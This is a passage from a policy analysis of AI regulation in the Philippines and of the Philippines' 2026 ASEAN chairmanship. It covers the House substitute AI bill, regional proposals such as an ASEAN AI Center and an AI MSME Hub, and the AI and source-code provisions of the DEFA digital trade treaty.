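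The Manila Times (2026) reported that Representative Javier Miguel Benitez, who leads the House working group on AI, combined 26 bills, three resolutions and a speech into one substitute bill. It has the same short title as Romualdez's bill, the Artificial Intelligence Development and Regulation Act, and includes a bill of rights. It would create an AI commission in phases under the DICT, which would have to meet set readiness conditions before using its powers. The bill would also ban some of the most harmful uses of AI, including AI-made abuse imagery and AI-enabled vote manipulation.

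The substitute bill has more provisions on building AI than on restricting it, according to Philstar.com's *Proposed AI bill gains momentum in Congress* (2026). It would fund computing access for Filipino researchers and promote AI in schools and small businesses.

Progress on the bill has been slow. In May 2026 a policy centre at the University of the Philippines held a forum on it with 138 participants from industry, universities and public bodies (UP CIDS, 2026). The centre presented the results at the working group's second meeting on 13 July, according to UP CIDS's *DSPPP submits policy brief on AI governance to House of Representatives*. There is no sign that the House had voted on the bill by early December, and the bill would still need the Senate's approval and the president's signature.

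Narrower bills moved faster, evidently because lawmakers found it easier to agree on particular harms than on a general AI law. In June 2026, all 284 House members voting supported a child safety bill that covers AI-generated abuse material (Licsi, *House approves child online safety bill on third reading*, 2026). The House also passed a bill against troll farms that covers AI-made images, video and audio released without disclosure and meant to mislead (Newsbytes.PH, *House passes bill targeting troll farms, fake accounts*, 2026).

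### What became of the regional plan

There is no public evidence that the executive ever adopted Romualdez's plan or that the Philippines tabled a legal text in ASEAN. This is not conclusive, because ASEAN drafts often circulate privately. But the government's published aims for its year as chair focused instead on helping small firms use AI. In mid-November, Finance Secretary Frederick Go was still calling for responsible adoption to support jobs and business (Silvestre, 2026, *Asean signs digital economy pact as PH pushes responsible AI adoption*). The Philippines would also have struggled to offer a regional law "based on" national legislation that its own Congress had not passed.

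After Romualdez's speakership ended in September 2025, his successor, Faustino Dy III, took part of the idea to the ASEAN Inter-Parliamentary Assembly (AIPA), a forum of the members' parliaments that cannot legislate for the region. The Philippine House held AIPA's presidency in 2026. In February, Dy urged the parliaments to pursue legislation on responsible AI so that "our laws, oversight, and shared standards move forward together", as Lalu (2026) reported. He was asking for national laws that develop in parallel, a more modest aim than one legal framework for ASEAN.

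AIPA returned to the subject in November, when the senior deputy speaker, Ferdinand Hernandez, called for parliaments to work together on the threats from AI (Orcullo, 2026, *Hernandez Urges ASEAN Collaboration to Tackle AI's Growing Threat*). Two days later, Dy asked the delegates to turn AIPA's resolutions in general into national laws (Orcullo, 2026, *Dy Urges AIPA Members to Transform Resolutions into Laws for ASEAN Progress*).

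The most concrete result was the ASEAN Inter-Parliamentary Assembly's (AIPA) support for a Philippine proposal to set up an ASEAN AI Center, according to Radyo Pilipinas' *AIPA, suportado ang panukalang pagtatatag ng ASEAN AI Center* (2026). The proposal is for an institution rather than a law, and governments would still have to agree to create and fund it. The reports of AIPA's support came after the final leaders' summit under the Philippine chair, so Manila had lost its best chance to put the proposal to the leaders as host.

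### Binding or voluntary rules?

Much of the case for binding rules concerns unequal protection. Tupaz, Huesca and Bayongan (2026), in *Where does the Philippines stand on AI regulation?*, accept that ASEAN's guides give governments useful flexibility but object that people and firms may get different levels of protection depending on the country. In the lending example, a bank might have to give borrowers an explanation in one member state but not in another.

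Companies that operate across borders face a related problem. *Philippines to propose ASEAN legal framework for AI in 2026* (2024), a note by the consultancy Access Partnership, described the region's approach as fragmented, with governments at different stages. This supports a common law, but not national laws as such, because eleven conflicting statutes could leave the region more fragmented than one voluntary guide does. Parallel legislation of the kind Dy wants would help only if the parliaments coordinated it.

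In its *Position Paper on House Bills Promoting the Development and Regulation*, the Philippine Commission on Human Rights recommended a single "mother bill" with human rights impact assessments and an independent oversight body. The proposal applies only to the Philippines, but it addresses the main gap in the ASEAN guide, which is that companies assess their own risks and nobody reviews their assessments.

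The strongest reason to act regionally is that some harms cross borders. Dy made this point about terrorism and extremism, and it is also true of deepfake fraud. A Philippine law that punishes scammers in Manila cannot make a neighbouring country investigate scammers on its own territory. Existing cooperation on crime could handle some of these cases without an AI treaty.

Business groups have been prominent on the other side. The US-ASEAN Business Council said ASEAN's approach is lighter than the European Union's AI Act because its members differ in digital readiness, institutions and systems of government. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs similarly argued in the National Law Review that guidance suits a diverse region where many markets are at an early stage. Both speak for companies that would bear the cost of regulation, but their point about capacity is sound because inspectors and algorithm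 auditors are expensive. Even the Philippine substitute bill would delay its commission's powers until the commission is ready.

Unequal capacity does not rule out binding rules, though. Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, said that DEFA, ASEAN's digital trade treaty, reflects members' different levels of readiness (CNA, *ASEAN countries sign world's first region-wide digital economy pact*, 2026). An AI treaty could likewise give poorer members more time. Governments would be harder to persuade, however, because an AI treaty would not offer them market access in return for their commitments, as a trade agreement does.

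Differences between political systems are a more serious obstacle. ASEAN's members include democracies, one-party states and Myanmar, and some governments could use a duty to suppress harmful AI content as a tool of censorship. In the Philippines too, media advocates feared that a bill against online disinformation would threaten free speech and asked lawmakers to prioritize a broad framework for responsible AI, according to Eco-Business' *Philippine anti-online disinformation bill feared to threaten freedom of speech*. This objection is much weaker against rules on lending, hiring or medical AI.

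Opponents also argue that the Philippines would be regulating too early. Ferrer (2026), in *AI legislation taking a wrong turn in the Philippines*, wrote that the bills seek to regulate an AI economy that the country does not have. Ferrer sees a more direct danger in the loss of routine work in outsourcing, which employed 1.57 million people in 2023 and produced 7.4% of national output. Benitez answers that a credible law would be an asset to Philippine business: "We should not stifle innovation, but we regulate the risk." The effect on investment is hard to judge before such a law exists. But the Philippines mostly imports its AI, and imported systems can still harm its citizens, so the lack of a domestic industry is a better argument against strict rules for developers than against duties on the banks, employers and hospitals that use AI.

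Singapore's framework shaped the voluntary guide, but in September 2026 its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the United Nations that countries need common rules, testing standards and perhaps a new international institution to manage AI risks, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026). Singapore could raise common rules within ASEAN as its next chair, but Balakrishnan's proposal was for the UN.

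## What did the 2026 chairmanship achieve on AI?

The most substantial result of the Philippine chairmanship was DEFA, ASEAN's binding treaty on digital trade, which lists AI among its subjects. The Philippines' own AI plans were mostly about helping small firms use the technology. ASEAN's leaders welcomed these plans in May 2026, but there is little public evidence that they progressed much further by the end of the year.

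### The agenda of November 2025

President Marcos launched the chairmanship in Intramuros, Manila, on 14 November 2025. He announced three priorities under the theme "Navigating Our Future, Together" and gave AI a role in each (Marcos, 2025, *Speech by President Ferdinand R. Marcos Jr. at the National Launch*).

- **Peace and Security Anchors:** early warning systems, monitoring of activity at sea, and disaster relief.
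- **Prosperity Corridors:** easier trade, digitalisation, and support for small firms.
- **People Empowerment:** health care, education, opportunities for young people, and services for families and the elderly.

Marcos wanted the economic uses of AI to be "safe, ethical, responsible, equitable, and sustainable", but he proposed no rule or regulator to make them so. He also did not mention the legal framework that Romualdez, by then no longer Speaker, had promised in Davos.

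The choice of lead agencies may help explain this emphasis, since each had reason to treat AI as a tool for work it was already doing. Marcos named the departments of foreign affairs, trade and industry, and social welfare as the leads for ASEAN's three pillars. The DICT, which had represented the country at the Bletchley and Seoul summits on AI safety, was not among them.

### Cebu: small firms, computing and energy

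By the time the leaders met in Cebu on 8 May 2026, conflict in the Middle East had shifted attention to energy. In *Opening Statement of President Ferdinand R. Marcos Jr*, Marcos cited "heightened volatility" and put energy security first among three urgent priorities for the plenary. AI came up under energy security, as a way to improve energy forecasting and manage electricity grids.

AI remained part of the economic programme. The leaders welcomed 19 Priority Economic Deliverables, including "AI-Powered MSME Growth", the signing of DEFA and a regional centre for creative industries. Micro, small and medium enterprises (MSMEs) make up about 95% of businesses in ASEAN, so the AI deliverable could reach many firms. However, the leaders set no target in their passages on AI for MSMEs for how many should adopt it, or by when.

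The most concrete proposal under this heading was the AI MSME Hub, which the leaders described in the ASEAN chair's statement from Cebu. It would offer small firms tools, training and advice. A furniture exporter in Cebu, for example, might get software that drafts product descriptions in other ASEAN languages, a course for its staff, and advice on which system to buy.

The hub's more ambitious aim was to help close the "sovereign compute gap", the leaders' term for the region's shortage of computing power under its own control. It would do this by sharing computers on an industrial scale. The leaders welcomed the proposal but only "noted" its objectives, and they named no budget, staff, location or opening date. GMA News' *PH pushes AI hub proposal to support MSMEs* (2026) accurately described the hub as a Philippine proposal.

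A separate computing project was further along. The leaders welcomed the establishment of ASEAN's first shared high-performance computing facility, which is open to all eleven members. Its graphics processors provide 4.2 petaflops of computing power, or 4,200 trillion calculations a second. It is meant for research, including work on AI, large datasets and scientific simulation. The leaders did not credit it to the Philippines or give its cost, and it is unclear how much researchers have used it.

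For AI development, 4.2 petaflops is very little. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip released in 2022, delivers roughly one petaflop at the 16-bit precision common in AI training, and about a fifteenth of that at the 64-bit precision used in scientific simulation. The facility therefore equals roughly four to sixty H100s, depending on which precision the figure refers to. Leading AI companies train their models on tens of thousands of chips or more. University researchers could use the facility to adapt small models or analyse medical data, but it could not supply the industrial-scale computing that the Philippines wanted for the hub.

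The leaders mostly offered encouragement on the social side of Marcos's agenda. They acknowledged the uses of AI in diagnosis, surgery and patient monitoring, and the progress of AI Ready ASEAN, an existing initiative on AI in education. They also welcomed Philippine leadership in convening policy talks on AI's effects on news and information. Marcos's agenda also included security uses of AI. The leaders adopted a declaration on maritime cooperation and backed a new framework for disaster response, but their paragraphs on these two subjects do not mention AI.

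Some of this work may receive outside funding. Esguerra (2026), in *ASEAN rewrites charter for first time in nearly 20 years*, reports that Marcos looked forward to planned Asian Development Bank support for AI readiness and several other programmes, but gives no amount.

### Was the declaration on AI for small firms adopted?

At Cebu, the leaders "looked forward to" the adoption of the ASEAN Leaders' Declaration on AI-Powered MSME Growth but did not adopt it. In the same statement, they used "adopted" for the declarations on maritime cooperation and on youth and climate. THEPHILBIZNEWS's *AI, MSMEs, and digital trade anchor ASEAN's new growth strategy* (2026) correctly described the AI declaration as expected to be adopted.

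The Nation Thailand, by contrast, listed the declaration among the summit's results. The headline on Esguerra's report also said that ASEAN had adopted "climate, AI accords", but the article names no AI accord. It covers an amendment to the ASEAN Charter, the declaration on youth and climate, and a statement on disaster response. On AI, Esguerra reports only that the leaders recognised its usefulness in energy forecasting, monitoring food systems and delivering social protection.

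No text or report of the leaders adopting the declaration appears to have come out by early December, so its adoption later in the year remains unconfirmed. This absence is weak evidence against adoption, because ASEAN summits approve many documents at once and reporters cover only a few of them. A different Philippine-led declaration did get attention in November. According to Silvestre (2026), in *UN chief urges Asean to widen access to AI benefits*, the leaders adopted it to protect workers from recruitment fraud, such as online job advertisements that draw people into trafficking or scam operations.

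The content of the AI declaration is equally uncertain. At Cebu the leaders stated only its purpose, to "institutionalize" the year's initiatives and turn them into "concrete, region-wide actions" for small firms. Even if the leaders did adopt it, a declaration is soft law and would not oblige any government to pay for the hub.

The Philippines also planned to host an ASEAN AI Summit in September 2026. The leaders expected it to gather businesses' views and build partnerships for adopting AI. It is not clear whether the summit took place or what came of it. If it did take place, it most likely produced advice and business contacts rather than government commitments, because its stated purpose was consultation.

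### DEFA: a binding treaty with an uncertain AI article

ASEAN's trade ministers signed the Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA) in Pasay, Metro Manila, on 14 November 2026. The next day, Marcos handed the agreement to ASEAN's Secretary-General, Kao Kim Hourn, at the opening of the leaders' summit, according to Xinhua's *49th ASEAN Summit kicks off in Philippines* (2026). *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement* (Cepeda, 2026) reported that DEFA is ASEAN's first standalone, legally binding treaty on the digital economy and will replace a 2019 agreement on electronic commerce.

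The Philippines deserves credit for finishing the treaty, though not for starting it. Negotiations had begun in September 2023, when Indonesia was chair. On 7 May 2026, the day before the Cebu summit, the economic ministers told their officials to settle every remaining issue. The officials did so in Manila between 27 and 29 May. ASEAN (2026) published the officials' account of the result, which lists these areas:

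- online trade within and between countries
- electronic payments and digital identity
- privacy and the governance of data
- cybersecurity and safety online
- competition policy
- emerging technologies such as AI
- the movement of digital workers between countries

Members signed DEFA before the public could see what it requires of them on AI. The text was still unpublished on 15 November, according to *東協11國簽署數位經濟框架協定DEFA，條文尚未公布* (2026), an article on the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞. The article compares two news agencies' reports of the speech that the Philippine trade secretary, Cristina Roque, gave at the signing. According to its summaries, the reports differ on what the treaty covers, and neither lists AI.

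Earlier documents suggest that the duty is to cooperate. In ASEAN's *Framework for Negotiating DEFA* (2023), members aimed to set up "mechanisms for regulatory cooperation" on emerging topics such as AI, so that standards and regulations could keep up with the technology. At Cebu the leaders again wrote of "cooperation on emerging technologies such as AI". If the final article follows this wording, governments would have to exchange information and perhaps work towards compatible standards. They would not have to pass an AI law or test any system before its release, and a person refused a loan by a bank using AI would gain no new right to an explanation.

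This is why "legally binding" can mislead. A treaty can bind its members to every article even if some articles require very little. For instance, it can set firm rules on electronic documents but include only a promise to hold talks about AI.

DEFA's source code provision could affect AI regulation more directly. Singapore's trade ministry said that the agreement covers source code protection as well as AI (Abu Hassan, 2026, *ASEAN Set To Sign Digital Economy Agreement In November*). In other trade agreements, such clauses typically stop a government from demanding a company's source code as a condition of selling software in its market, often with exceptions for regulators. A clause without a broad exception could obstruct the kind of algorithm audits proposed in House Bill 13, the AI bill that Romualdez filed in 2025. DEFA's wording is not yet available, so it is unclear whether the two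 would conflict.

### When DEFA takes effect

DEFA is due to enter into force 180 days after the signing, according to both Cepeda and Ranosa-Joshi (2026), in *Asean's economic agenda gets big push as ministers seal concrete outcomes*. That would be around 13 May 2027, somewhat later than the "early 2027" the ASEAN Secretariat expects.

National approval could change when the treaty takes effect. A Philippine trade official told BusinessWorld in March that the text would go through each country's procedures and that the Philippines would have to ratify it. The 180 days may be meant to allow time for this, or the treaty may take effect first for the members that are ready. It was signed but not yet in force when the Philippine chairmanship ended.

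Members will also move at different speeds. Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, said that countries ready for an initiative could go ahead and let others join later. A few members could, for example, allow data to flow between them in one industry, with safeguards for privacy and national security. This makes agreement easier among eleven unequal economies, but a small firm's benefits will depend on which countries it trades with. Gan's examples of early projects were digital payments, digital identities for businesses and electronic trade documents, none of which is an AI project.

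The economic forecasts behind the treaty warrant some caution. ASEAN officials expect the region's digital economy to reach about $1 trillion by 2030 on current trends, and they cite studies suggesting that DEFA could double that. But according to Cepeda, a report by Google, the investment company Temasek and the consultancy Bain estimates the digital economy at $368 billion in 2026 and forecasts that it will pass $1 trillion only by 2035. Growing from $368 billion to $1 trillion by 2030 would require growth of about 28% a year. The two forecasts may define the digital economy differently, but the gap is large enough to make the suggested doubling doubtful.

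Labour groups criticised a lack of transparency in how governments had made the agreement and asked for public consultations and safeguards, according to the Daily Tribune's *DEFA* news page. Governments commonly keep trade texts confidential during negotiations, but withholding the text is harder to justify after the signing, when the public can no longer influence it.

### How far each result got

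| Result | Stage reached | Money and staff | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI MSME Hub | Proposed by the Philippines, welcomed by the leaders in May | None announced at Cebu | No |
| Leaders' Declaration on AI-Powered MSME Growth | Awaiting adoption in May, later adoption unconfirmed | Unknown | No, even if adopted |
| ASEAN AI Summit | Planned for September, outcome unconfirmed | Unknown | No |
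| Shared computing facility | Established by May, extent of use unclear | 4.2 petaflops of computing power, no budget or staff announced at Cebu | No |
| DEFA | Signed on 14 November, due in force in 2027 | Implementation plans in preparation | Yes, once in force |

Marcos judged the whole chairmanship a success and pointed to more than 100 outcomes on trade, security and regional cooperation (Sarabia, 2026, *Marcos hails Philippines' ASEAN chairship, highlights over 100 outcomes*). The number is a poor measure of progress on AI because it covers every field and counts a treaty and a short statement equally. Virata (2026), in *DEFA, power grid cited as ASEAN chairship milestones*, highlighted DEFA and work on a regional electricity grid, including plans for an undersea link between Sabah in Malaysia and the Philippine island of Mindanao.

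The Singapore Business Federation welcomed DEFA, but its chief executive told Cepeda that the main test would be "what businesses experience on the ground". Analysts quoted in China Daily's *ASEAN urged to gear up for a digital pact* (2026) proposed a different test: whether governments could respond to the risks of technologies such as AI. The year's published results provide little evidence on this second test, since nearly all of the Philippine proposals were about spreading the use of AI.

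### Is the digital divide the bigger problem?

One could object that the Philippine agenda should have started with reliable internet access and digital records, since a market trader without them has little use for an AI tool. Most of the benefits of an AI hub could go to firms in Manila or Singapore that are already online, which would widen the gap between them and everyone else.

In Manila on 16 November, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, named both AI governance and digital inclusion as priorities and asked for developing countries to have a stronger voice in setting the rules, Silvestre reported. The two aims overlap in the hub, whose training and advice could help firms with few digital skills. The objection is more persuasive against spending on shared AI computers, which would not help a business that cannot get online. The year produced firmer commitments on payments,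 trade documents and data than on AI, and those commitments are closer to what most small firms need first.

### What passes to Singapore

On 19 September, before the final summit, Roque passed the gavel of the economic ministers' meeting to Singapore's Gan. Singapore's year as ASEAN chair starts on 1 January 2027.

At the closing ceremony on 17 November, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong called for further steps towards a single ASEAN market in which companies can operate more easily across borders, Xinhua reported. Gan's economic priorities for 2027 match Wong's theme of integration and partnerships, and he hoped a free trade agreement with Canada would be signed that year. Singapore also intends to advance a framework for the green economy. Neither leader was reported to have announced a separate AI programme for ASEAN, although Singapore's foreign minister had proposed common AI safeguards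 at the United Nations in September.

Singapore will preside over DEFA's first months in force, when members will have to decide how much work to put into cooperating on AI. The AI MSME Hub has no such treaty to support it. The Philippines could build the hub with its own money and open it to firms from neighbouring countries, but regional funding would need the other ten members' agreement.
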